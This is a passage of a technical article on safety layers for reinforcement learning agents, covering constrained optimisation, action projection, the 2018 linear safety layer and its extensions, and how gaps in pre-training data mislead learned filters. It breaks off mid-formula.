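# Safety layers trained separately from a reinforcement learning policy, and the case for training safety together with the policy

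## What a safety layer is and how it can be combined with a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In its basic form, nothing stops the agent from doing damage while it learns. A robot that learns to drive by bumping into things may break itself or hurt someone. One remedy is a safety layer, a module between the agent and the world that checks each action the agent proposes and changes it if it looks dangerous. Papers also call it a safety filter or a safeguard. Engineers often build or train the layer first, then leave it fixed while the agent learns its task. Others make safety part of what the agent learns, and researchers disagree about which approach works better.

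### Reward, policy and critic

Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive to a goal across a room with obstacles. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, here its position, its speed and the locations of the obstacles, and it takes an *action*, such as a push in some direction. It then receives a *reward*, a number that might be positive for progress towards the goal and slightly negative for every second that passes. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. A *task policy* is one that aims to earn this reward, as opposed to one meant only to keep the robot safe.

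Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, if the robot follows a given policy from then on. The algorithm estimates this function from experience, and the estimate is called the *critic*. *Policy gradient* methods move the policy's parameters θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected return J, using the rule θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the size of the step. Repeating this step is called *policy optimisation*. Most current algorithms learn a policy and a critic at the same time and use the critic to estimate the gradient ∇J(θ).

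### Limits on cost

A designer could discourage crashes by subtracting points from the reward, but would then have to guess how many points a crash is worth. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two matters apart. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, say 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 if it does not, and the problem becomes

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected sum of (discounted) costs, and d is a limit that the designer picks. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing the constraint and list this one among the most popular.

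The limit d applies to expected cost, so a policy can meet it and still cause rare accidents. Suppose d is 0.05, each collision has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. A robot that hits someone in one run out of 100 has an expected cost of 0.01, well within the limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to the formulation because it permits such rare catastrophes. The stricter alternative requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1, which is hard to guarantee for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical in a random environment, because the cost of a step is random and may have no upper bound.

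A limit on every step also forces the designer to look ahead. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall a few centimetres away has not hit it yet, but can no longer brake in time. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the *safe set*, the states from which the robot can keep satisfying it at all future times. Let h(s) be positive when state s violates the constraint, and consider the policy that keeps the largest value of h along the future path as small as possible. If h still becomes positive under that policy, the starting state is outside the safe set.

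The standard way to train under a limit on expected cost is the Lagrangian method. It folds the constraint into a single objective,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

in which the weight λ acts as a price on danger. Policy optimisation raises L, and the algorithm also adjusts the price by λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d), without letting it fall below zero. While the robot crashes too often the price climbs, and once the cost drops under the limit the price comes down again. The usual version, which *SGPC* (2026) sets out, keeps two critics, one for reward and one for cost, and updates the policy and λ in turn. The critic for cost is an example of a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how much danger or cost lies ahead for a given state and action.

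The method is easy to implement, but *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that it often violates the constraints during training, since the value of λ at any given moment may still produce an unsafe policy. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in terms of control engineering. Because λ depends only on the sum of past violations, it reacts late and overshoots, and the constraint value swings above and below its limit.

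### How the layer corrects an action

A safety layer works on single actions instead of averages. The task policy outputs a proposed action, the layer outputs the executed action, and any step at which the two differ is an intervention. Hsu and colleagues break the job into monitoring and intervening, usually with a fallback manoeuvre such as braking in reserve. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) sorts existing layers by what they do with a rejected action: some replace it with the fallback, while others *project* it, which means they execute the closest action that satisfies the constraints. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the projection of a proposed action a in state x as

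minimise ½‖u − a‖² over all actions u, subject to s(x, u) ≤ 0,

where s is a function that is positive for unsafe actions. Say the robot proposes to drive at 1 metre per second towards a wall, and at that distance anything up to 0.4 is safe. A layer that falls back on braking stops the robot. Projection slows it to 0.4.

The hard part is obtaining s. Engineers who know the robot's equations of motion can derive it. One popular tool is the control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of a safe set and positive inside it (the opposite sign convention from the h above). The layer allows only actions under which h shrinks no faster than a set limit, for instance dh/dt ≥ −h. If h is the distance to the wall in metres and the robot can set its speed directly, this rule lets it approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.4 metres per second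 from 0.4 metres away. Another tool, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the crash states to compute the largest possible safe set. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Derived layers come with proofs, which hold as long as the equations and the assumed bounds on disturbances are correct.

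Designers build a learned layer from data instead of equations. They collect the data, often before the task policy exists (pre-training), and fit a model to them. The model may be a safety critic, or it may predict a safety signal, a measured quantity that must stay within a limit, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The first layer to predict a safety signal, in 2018, used a linear approximation. Learned layers can handle camera images and robots too complicated for reachability analysis, but Hsu and colleagues warn that layers built on neural critics carry no guarantees. They add that a critic trained on a yes-or-no failure signal can learn only by experiencing failures. Engineers can combine the two families by training a fallback manoeuvre and then verifying it at run time with a model of the dynamics.

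### Needless interventions and missed dangers

A safety layer can err by intervening when the proposed action is harmless or by allowing an action that ends in a crash. Papers label these errors in conflicting ways. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), a false positive is a needless warning. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use the same term for an unsafe step that their safety critic rated as safe. The terms "needless intervention" and "missed danger" are harder to confuse. A missed danger can be catastrophic, while a needless warning may be only an inconvenience. But a layer that always brakes to avoid missing any danger also prevents the robot from reaching its destination.

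The two errors tend to occur in different situations. In a nominal situation, such as open floor with nothing within stopping distance, every ordinary proposal is safe, so the layer's only possible mistake is to intervene needlessly. Missed dangers occur in near-obstacle situations, where some ordinary proposals would cause a collision at once or make a later one unavoidable. Most driving is nominal. If the robot spends 950 of 1,000 steps on open floor and proposes something dangerous in each of the other 50, a layer that never intervenes is right 95% of the time.

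In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) ran an experiment with a similar setup. A simulated ball had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block that appeared only in the camera image. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random pushes and labelled an action a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. They then trained filters to score actions and set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical procedure that uses held-out hazards to cap the share of hazards a filter lets through, here at 2%.

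One filter took its input from a world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe next. It passed 1.8% of all hazards, in line with the cap, but 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. In all 600 pairs, the filter classified the action the same way in both scenes. The world model's internal representation had omitted the block, and the filter's good performance on the walls had kept its overall pass rate low. A filter with its own image encoder, trained on the safety labels alone, passed 2.9% of the block hazards.

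The same experiment also showed how needless interventions can reduce performance. The filter that could not detect the block refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached only 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% when there was no filter. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. This filter refused 4% of safe actions when the cap was loosened to 20%, and 67% when it was tightened to 0.2%. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other robots.

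Keswani and colleagues found a similar gap on DroneRun, a simulated flying task. When their safety critic rated an executed action as safe, no violation followed in 94.4% of cases. But the critic had also rated as safe 25.7% of the steps that a violation did follow. Both figures can be true because safe steps greatly outnumbered unsafe ones. The second figure is a rough measure of the critic's errors, since they judged each step by the whole rest of the episode and later actions may have caused some of the violations.

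### Four arrangements

The simplest way to combine a safety layer with a learning agent is to train the task policy alone and add the layer when the robot is deployed. The policy is then trained without any of the layer's interventions. Nothing prevents crashes during training, but crashes are tolerable in a simulator.

A designer can instead switch on a fixed layer from the first day of training. Every action the policy proposes then passes through the layer, so the robot trains under the same filtering it will have when it is put to work. Markgraf and colleagues distinguish two ways of treating the layer during training. If it counts as part of the environment, the learning algorithm runs unchanged, and the layer's corrections are treated as part of how the environment responds to a push. If it counts as the last stage of the policy, the gradient has to pass back through the projection.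 Training doesn't change the layer's own parameters in either case.

The layer and the policy can also learn together. The layer then updates on data from the improving policy, while the policy adapts to the changing layer. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) mentions layers of this kind, which are optimised jointly with the controller but require extra assumptions such as perfect knowledge of the system.

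Finally, the system may have no safety layer. Safety then enters through the training objective, as in the Lagrangian method, and the robot executes whatever action the policy proposes. "Integrated training" covers both this arrangement and joint learning, because both make safety part of policy optimisation.

Some working systems fit more than one category. Keswani and colleagues learn from a fixed dataset, and for the first 100,000 steps they train only the critics, so that the policy's first updates use critics that have already been trained. For another 900,000 steps they train the critics and the policy at the same time, with the safety critic steering the policy in states it rates as unsafe. The policy does not influence the critics, because optimising everything jointly can make training unstable. In use, the policy generates 16 candidate actions, the safety critic screens them, and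 the robot executes the most promising action that passes, so the critic also acts as a safety layer.

The main argument for separation is that engineers can build and check a safety layer once, independently of any task, and then reuse it with any later policy. They can train the task policy for reward alone, and Oh and colleagues prove that with a perfect safety filter, the policy loses no performance in the long run.

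The main argument for integration is that a policy trained without the safety layer chooses poorly once the layer is added. It may repeatedly push against the safety limits and be stopped by the layer, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe as chattering. If safety is part of policy optimisation, the policy can learn routes that seldom need correcting. A layer that learns alongside the policy also gets its data from the states the robot actually reaches.

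## The linear safety layer of 2018

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a safety layer pre-trained on recorded data. They intended it for systems such as data-centre cooling plants, where temperatures and pressures must always stay below fixed thresholds. They wanted no violations, even while the agent was learning. Penalties in the reward can't achieve that, because the agent has to break a constraint many times before the penalties change its behaviour.

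A valve or a motor accepts any value in a range, so engineers can't check every possible action with a classifier trained on old data, as they could if the agent chose from a short list. Plants keep logs, but these record the decisions of human operators and complicated control software, and nobody can write down the rule behind those decisions. Earlier methods for learning safely from logs needed that rule to work out the long-run effects of actions. Dalal and colleagues needed only single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They argued that this is enough for many physical systems, where the consequences of an action show up quickly.

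Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) had already built a similar projection-based layer, *OptLayer*, and tested it on robot reaching tasks in simulation and in the real world. An expert had to write its constraints by hand, and an iterative solver had to run every time the policy chose an action. The 2018 layer learns its constraints from data, in a form simple enough to need no solver.

### Predicting the next safety signal

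Let c(s) be the safety signal in state s, and let C be the limit it must not exceed. For a robot on a line with a wall at position 1, the signal could be the robot's position, with a limit a little below 1. The layer predicts the signal one step ahead:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here s′ is the next state and a is the action, a list of numbers such as the thrust of each engine. A small neural network takes the state s and outputs g(s), a list of the same length. Each entry of g(s) is how much the signal rises per unit of the matching entry of a. If an entry of g(s) is 0.1, a value of 1 in the matching entry of a raises the signal by 0.1. The product g(s)ᵀa adds up these effects.

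The model is linear in the action but not in the state. The network can output a different g for each state, so the same push can have a large predicted effect in one state and a small one in another. Within any one state, doubling the push doubles the predicted change, and a push of zero gives a predicted change of zero.

Pre-training fits the network by ordinary regression. Over all recorded steps (s, a, s′), it looks for the weights that minimise

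Σ (c(s′) − c(s) − g(s)ᵀa)².

Each constraint has its own network. None of them learns how the whole system moves, only how one signal responds to the action.

### The smallest sufficient correction

Call the proposed action μ. The layer executes the action that solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² over a, subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ for every constraint i.

This is a projection whose constraints come from the learned model. Because the model is linear in a, each constraint permits all the actions on one side of a straight boundary. A standard solver could handle the problem, but Dalal and colleagues made one unnecessary by assuming that at most one constraint is active at a time, meaning that at most one forces a change to the action. They considered this reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is the nearest.

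With one active constraint, the solution takes a few lines of algebra. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(a, λ) = ½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c(s) + gᵀa − C).

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives a − μ + λg = 0, so the executed action is

a* = μ − λg.

The correction therefore points directly against g, the direction that lowers the signal fastest. An active constraint holds with equality, so c(s) + gᵀa* = C. Substituting a* into this equation gives c(s) + gᵀμ − λgᵀg = C, and hence

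λ = max(0, (gᵀμ + c(s) − C) / gᵀg).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would push the predicted signal over the limit. When it is negative, the proposal is already safe, and the maximum sets λ to zero. With several constraints, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the correction for the largest. The problem is convex, so under the stated assumption the result is the global optimum. The layer computes λ afresh at every step, unlike the weight with the same symbol in the Lagrangian method, which changes gradually during training.

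For example, suppose a robot has a signal of 0.85, a limit of 0.9 and g = 0.1, and the task policy proposes an action of 1.0. The predicted signal is 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit. The multiplier is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, so the executed action is 1.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the predicted signal down to 0.9. If the policy proposes the same action when the signal is 0.5, the numerator is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.3. Because this is negative, the multiplier is zero and the action passes unchanged.

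The layer can also reverse an action. If the signal has reached 0.95 and the proposed action is 0, the multiplier is again 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and the executed action is −0.5, which pushes the robot away from the wall.

In two dimensions, the correction affects only the movement towards the wall. If g is (0.1, 0), the first entry of the action moves the robot towards the wall and the second moves it alongside. At a signal of 0.85, a proposal of (1.0, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.8), so the robot still moves along the wall at the proposed speed.

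The assumption fails at corners. If there is a second wall at right angles to the first, with g = (0, 0.1) and the same signal and limit, the two multipliers for the proposal (1.0, 0.8) are 5 and 3. The layer applies only the larger one and executes (0.5, 0.8), which takes the second signal to 0.93, over its limit. The correct projection is (0.5, 0.5). If the policy repeats its proposal at the next step, the second multiplier is larger, so the layer corrects movement toward the second wall and ignores the first. These overshoots are small when each step is short, and Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no trouble in their experiments.

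The paper also suggests two ways to do without the assumption that only one constraint is active at a time. If no more than a few constraints can be active together, the layer can try every combination of them and keep the best action that satisfies all the constraints. It can also merge two constraints into one, for instance by treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal. In a rough test on the paper's simplest task, merging gave similar results.

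Before settling on the linear model, Dalal and colleagues tried a network that takes in both state and action and predicts the signal with no restriction on its form. To correct an action, they had to run gradient descent on an objective that combined the distance from the proposed action with the predicted violation. This produced safe actions, but it was slow and numerically unstable, could stop at a local minimum, and needed a hand-tuned weight for every constraint. The linear version takes almost no computation and is differentiable almost everywhere, so a learning algorithm can pass gradients through it.

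### The Ball and Spaceship tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent steers a ball towards a target that jumps to a new random place every 2 seconds. The ball has to stay between 0 and 1 in Ball-1D, and inside a cube with sides of length 1 in Ball-3D. The agent sets the ball's velocity directly, once every four time steps, and sees only a noisy estimate of the target's position. The reward is 1 when the ball is on the target and falls to zero at a distance of about 0.32.

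In the Spaceship tasks, the agent controls two thrusters, so its actions set forces instead of velocities, and the ship keeps moving when the engines are off. Spaceship-Corridor has two parallel walls 1 unit apart, and Spaceship-Arena has four walls that form a diamond. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing before that. In all four tasks, a violation ends the episode.

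The layer's limits are stricter than the real ones. They require the ball to stay between 0.1 and 0.9, and the tip of the ship to stay at least 0.05 from each wall. This margin lets the layer act after the object crosses the stricter limit but before it hits anything. A data centre could do the same by giving the layer a lower temperature cap than the operator's. Dalal and colleagues also assume that a real plant has a cautious backup controller that takes over near the limits, and the end of an episode represents that takeover. On this reading, the layer saves money by making takeovers rarer.

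The training data for each task came from 1,000 episodes in which the agent started at a random place and took random actions. Each constraint had its own network, with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons. Larger or different networks made little difference, and a lower prediction error didn't always mean a better safety layer.

The 2018 paper compared three versions of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm whose policy maps each state to a single action: DDPG with the fixed layer, plain DDPG, and DDPG with a penalty for coming near a wall. The penalty was −1 in the Ball tasks and −1,000 in the Spaceship tasks. It was tested with margins of 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.2 and 0.23 from the wall, and the main comparison used the best margin for each task. Every version was trained from 10 random seeds, with an evaluation episode after each training episode to count violations.

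### No violations and faster learning

No evaluation episode with the layer ended in a violation, on any task or with any seed, whereas a significant share of episodes with penalties did at all six margins. The best margin differed from task to task with no clear pattern, so a designer would have to search for it again for each new task, and the search would cause more crashes.

The layer also sped up learning. Plain DDPG reached a reasonable score on Ball-1D, but only its best seeds did on Ball-3D. Penalties helped on both tasks, but DDPG with the layer learned much faster and scored highest. On the Spaceship tasks, only DDPG with the layer learned to reach the target.

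Much of this advantage comes from the rule that a violation ends the episode. An untrained spaceship drifts into a wall long before it finds the target, so plain DDPG almost never receives a reward. The layer keeps the ship away from the walls, and because the space is closed, the ship soon reaches the target by chance. If the agent could continue after hitting a wall, the gap in learning speed would probably be smaller, but the gap in violations depends less on this rule.

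The comparison with penalties was also narrow. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalised strip but used only one penalty size in each domain. In the Spaceship tasks, one step inside the strip cancels the whole reward for reaching the target. The task reward there is never negative, so the highly negative scores they report for the penalised version must include the penalties and can't be compared directly with the scores of the other versions. In the Ball tasks, the widest strip covers some of the places where targets appear. The results show that a simple penalty is hard to tune and doesn't prevent violations, but not how the layer would compare with the Lagrangian method.

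The count of zero violations excludes pre-training. The random agent that collected the data ran without the safety layer, and each of its episodes ended at either a violation or the time limit. A plant with years of logs already has such data, but a new robot would have to risk violations to collect it.

Dalal and colleagues also tried to keep training the layer while the policy learned. They saw no benefit over pre-training alone and reported only the results for the fixed layer. This is evidence for keeping safety separate, but it comes from tasks where the layer had little left to learn. In the Ball tasks, the action is the velocity, so the ball's position changes by roughly the action times the length of the step. A nearly constant g describes this everywhere in the cube, and random actions are enough to find it. The pre-trained layer also already had no violations, so further training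 could not reduce them.

In the Corridor task, the policy gradually learned to make the turns that the safety layer had been making for it. In videos of the task, the ship becomes redder the more strongly the layer corrects it, and the red appears less often as training goes on.

### Why these tasks suited the layer

The tasks are small. The ball and the ship move in one, two or three dimensions among fixed walls, and the state contains everything that matters for safety. A thousand random episodes can cover this space fairly well, even if they miss some situations that a trained policy gets into. The motion is also smooth, so a small change in the action causes a small change in the signal. This isn't true of a robot arm touching a table, because the forces on it jump at the moment of contact.

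The slack had little effect on the agent's reward. In Ball-3D, the layer's stricter limits rule out almost half of the cube's volume (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), but targets appear only between 0.2 and 0.8 along each axis, so the agent gains nothing by entering the forbidden part. If targets had appeared close to the walls, the same slack would have reduced its reward.

Most importantly, a single corrected action could prevent nearly every danger. This is clearest for the ball, whose controller sets its velocity, so one correction can stop it or turn it around. The slack then only has to cover small errors and the four time steps between decisions.

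The model represents the spaceship's inertia poorly because it has a term for thrust but none for the distance the ship coasts. Suppose, with illustrative numbers and no damping, that the ship flies towards a wall at 0.2 per second, that full thrust changes its speed by 1 per second every second, and that a step lasts 0.1 seconds. In one step the ship coasts 0.02, while full thrust adds or removes only 0.005. Suppose also that the model has learned the effect of thrust correctly, as g = 0.005. The wall is at 1 and the layer's limit is at 0.95. If the ship is coasting at position 0.94 with its engines off, the model predicts that it will stay there, so the layer does nothing and the ship moves past the limit to 0.96.

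At 0.96 the signal is 0.01 over the limit, so the layer computes an action of −0.01 / 0.005 = −2. The thrusters can deliver only −1, so the ship brakes as hard as it can. At constant deceleration b, an object moving at speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, which here is 0.02. The ship stops at 0.98, so the slack is enough to keep it from reaching the wall. If it had been coasting at 0.4, it would have needed 0.08, and no correction at 0.96 could have stopped it in time.

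For an object with inertia, the slack has to be at least the stopping distance plus the distance the object covers before the layer reacts. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. A slack of 0.05 was enough in the Spaceship tasks, where damping also slowed the ship. A car capable of high speed that relied on slack alone would have to stay tens of metres from every obstacle, even when it was barely moving. Dalal and colleagues accept that an action can have long-term effects, but they limit their claim to systems where adjusting one or a few actions can restore safety, given reasonable slack.

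### When one step is not enough

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that enforce constraints at every step, point out that the layer's closed-form solution requires linear dynamics and a safe set of actions with a single flat boundary, and say that most real systems have neither. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, retested the layer on six tasks that included a walking robot and a simulated car, and found it comparatively ineffective. They attribute this to errors in the linear approximation and to correcting only one step at a time, since a single step isn't enough to recover from some states. Their test was also harder for the layer because they gave each method only a yes-or-no cost for each step, whereas the 2018 layer was designed for a signal that rises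 smoothly as danger approaches.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extends the layer directly and shows what happens when no safe action exists. It uses the same linear model, loss and 10-neuron networks for three agents that move in a plane and must not collide. The agents control their acceleration, so they have inertia like the spaceship. When two agents come close, each imposes a constraint on the other, so the assumption of one active constraint no longer holds and the layer goes back to a numerical solver.

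Under normal conditions, this version also had no violations, in training or afterwards. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder in two ways, by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing them at random after every step. In 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of those with disturbances, there was a moment when no available action satisfied the constraints. The solver returns nothing at such moments, so the layer can't correct the action when the danger is greatest. Compared with having no layer, it still cut collisions during training by 84% with unsafe starts, but by only 42% with disturbances.

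Their remedy was to let the solver exceed the limits at a steep price. The layer now minimises

‖a − μ‖² + ρ Σ εᵢ, subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ + εᵢ and εᵢ ≥ 0,

where εᵢ is the amount by which the predicted signal may exceed limit i, and ρ is a large constant, here 1,000. With ρ large enough, the answer is the same as before whenever a safe action exists. When none exists, the layer chooses an action that keeps the predicted violation small. This reduced collisions by about 98% in both hard conditions, from roughly 174,000 to 4,000 with unsafe starts and from 195,000 to 3,900 with disturbances. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude that the layer doesn't stop the agents from reaching their targets. Their own figures are less favourable for unsafe starts, where the average reward fell from −94 without a layer to −136 with the relaxed one. With disturbances it did not fall.

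The relaxed layer still checks only one step ahead, and its model still has no term for coasting. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds that term. Its model predicts the change in the whole state as f(s) + g(s)a, where f(s) is the change that would happen without any action. For the coasting spaceship, f(s) would contain the missing 0.02. *CAPSULE* also trains several copies of the model, each of which estimates its own prediction error, and uses the average estimate to widen the safety margin where predictions are less reliable. A control barrier function built on this model lets the layer start braking early.

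Narava and colleagues still train the model beforehand and keep it fixed, because learning the dynamics during policy optimisation can make both the model and the policy unstable. But they train a second network alongside the policy to imitate the layer's past corrections. They add this network's output to each proposed action before the layer checks it, so the layer has less to correct. They report far fewer violations than existing methods on simulated robots, at a similar level of reward.

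*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps the closed-form correction with a single constraint but replaces the safety signal. Its simulated four-legged robot may stumble and then fall several steps later, and a distance measured at the time of the stumble does little to predict the fall. The paper's safety critic instead estimates the probability that the robot will stay up for the next H steps. The layer makes the smallest change to the action that keeps this estimate from dropping too fast, so a one-step correction can respond to a danger many steps away.

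The critic learns from the robot's falls as an exploring or partly trained policy generates data. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained only on recent data would become worse at recognizing them. Ju and colleagues therefore store the unsafe steps separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training. When they pushed the robot, added noise to its actions or changed the terrain, it fell less often than with standard training. A larger H gave earlier warning of falls but made the critic harder to train and could make the layer too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

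## What pre-training data leave out

Designers usually judge a pre-trained layer by its average prediction error over the recorded steps. Most of those steps are far from danger, so a layer can have a small average error and still be wrong near obstacles.

In the earlier example, the robot's signal rises by g = 0.1 per unit of action and must not exceed 0.9. Suppose the layer has learned g = 0.05. At a signal of 0.85, the task policy proposes an action of 1.0. The layer predicts 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, which the limit allows, so it leaves the action unchanged and the signal reaches 0.95. At a signal of 0.5, the same error is harmless because the predicted signal of 0.55 and the actual signal of 0.6 are both far below the limit.

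If the layer makes this error only near the wall, the average error can still be small. Suppose every action has size 1, and g is correct in 98% of the recorded steps but half its true value in the other 2%. The prediction is off by 0.05 in those steps and exact in the rest, so the average error is only 0.001.

The wrong g also makes the next correction too large. At 0.95, the policy proposes 1.0 again. The layer predicts 1.0, which is 0.1 over the limit, so the multiplier is 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40 and the executed action is 1.0 − 40 × 0.05 = −1.0. Since the true g is twice the learned one, the signal falls to 0.85 instead of 0.9, and the cycle starts again. With the correct g, the robot would have moved to 0.9 and stayed there.

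An error in the other direction is safer but reduces performance. At 0.85, a layer that had learned g = 0.2 would cut the proposal from 1.0 to 0.25, although 0.5 would have been safe.

### Why the data contain little danger

When a robot acts at random, the data contain many slow approaches to obstacles but few fast ones. Suppose a spaceship without damping starts from rest, and full thrust changes its speed by 0.1 per step. After 25 steps of full thrust in one direction, its speed is 2.5. If it instead draws a random thrust at each step, anywhere between full forward and full reverse, the thrusts mostly cancel and its speed is typically about 0.3. A trained policy that heads straight for its target may regularly approach walls at high speed.

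Data collection also tends to stop when a limit is violated. In the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, a violation ended the episode, so each episode contained at most one step across the real limit and nothing about what happens afterwards. The random agent could still enter the strip between the real limit and the layer's stricter one. A plant's logs may not cover even that strip well. If a cautious backup controller takes over near the limits, the logs contain the results of that controller's actions there, but not what a less cautious action would have done.

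A working safety layer makes dangerous data even rarer. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes a way to train a policy to imitate a safety filter so that the agents can later do without it. According to the paper, filtered trajectories rarely visit some of the states in which an agent is close to an obstacle and moving towards it. The method therefore generates such states artificially and computes the filter's output for each, without moving any agent. This requires a filter that already works well in those states, which a designer who is still training a safety layer does not have.

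A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help if it comes from the same kind of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) pre-trained the linear safety layer on 1 million random steps in PointPush1, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a box. The layer did no better than the paper's own method on either reward or cost, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function. The comparison covered only this task and didn't test whether poor coverage caused the errors. Some designers collect dangerous data on purpose, and *Learning to be Safe* (2020) argues that a safety critic's pre-training data must include unsafe actions.

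### Better regression, worse layer

Dalal and colleagues collected one dataset by drawing a new random action at every step, and another by drawing one random action per episode and repeating it until the episode ended. The network trained on repeated actions predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the safety layer built on it performed less well. They concluded that exploratory data matter more than a low validation error. They gave no figures for this comparison and didn't work out the mechanism.

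Suppose the robot moves in two dimensions, and every recorded action in some state near a wall is (1, 1). The signal rises by 0.1 each time. Sensitivities of g = (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05) all fit these data perfectly. If the first is true and the network learns the second, the layer will slow the robot's movement along the wall and leave its movement towards the wall unchanged. The validation data can't reveal the mistake, because they also contain only the action (1, 1). To find the right g, the network needs examples of different actions in similar states.

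In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured the same problem on simulated quadrotors. Their filter uses a learned model that is linear in the action and in a set of features of the state. Because the model makes errors, the filter adds a safety margin to each constraint. They first set the margin in the usual way, large enough to cover about 95% of the model's errors on held-out data from the policy that had collected the training data.

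The margin then failed on other policies, covering as little as 3% of the errors on trained quadrotor policies. Coverage tended to be lower the more a policy's actions differed from those of the policy used to collect the data. Kushwaha and Biron traced this to how they had collected the data, which was by running a trained policy and adding random noise to its actions. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the actions as a whole, so only about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. The regression therefore could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy chose it.

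As a result, the learned sensitivities were badly wrong. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The fourth estimate has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that more thrust from that motor makes the quadrotor sink. The predictions were still good on the held-out data, which contained only actions near the collecting policy's own.

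Raising the noise to 0.3 reduced the errors to between −25% and +12%. With models trained on this noisier data, median coverage on trained quadrotor policies rose to between 88% and 96%. On two simulated running robots it reached only 64% and 53%, perhaps because the model could not represent contact with the ground. Kushwaha and Biron also tried keeping the poor model and recalculating the margin on a new policy's data. This restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13 and left too little thrust to satisfy the altitude constraints reliably. Stronger noise is the better remedy, but it makes the quadrotor more likely to lose control while collecting the data.

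### A critic trained on cautious behaviour

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in filters that work from camera images. These filters use a world model to compress each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the scene. They are useful for dangers that are hard to write as an equation, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. People label recorded images as "failed" or "safe", and a network learns a margin function ℓ(z), which is positive for safe latent states z and negative for failures.

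A safety critic Q(z, a) then looks further ahead. It estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes action a now and acts as cautiously as possible afterwards. Training moves the critic towards

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′) over a′},

where z′ is the next latent state and γ is close to 1. The minimum keeps the worst value on the path, so a safe present can't make up for a spill later. A cautious policy learns alongside the critic and aims to choose the action with the highest Q.

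In use, the filter executes the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε).

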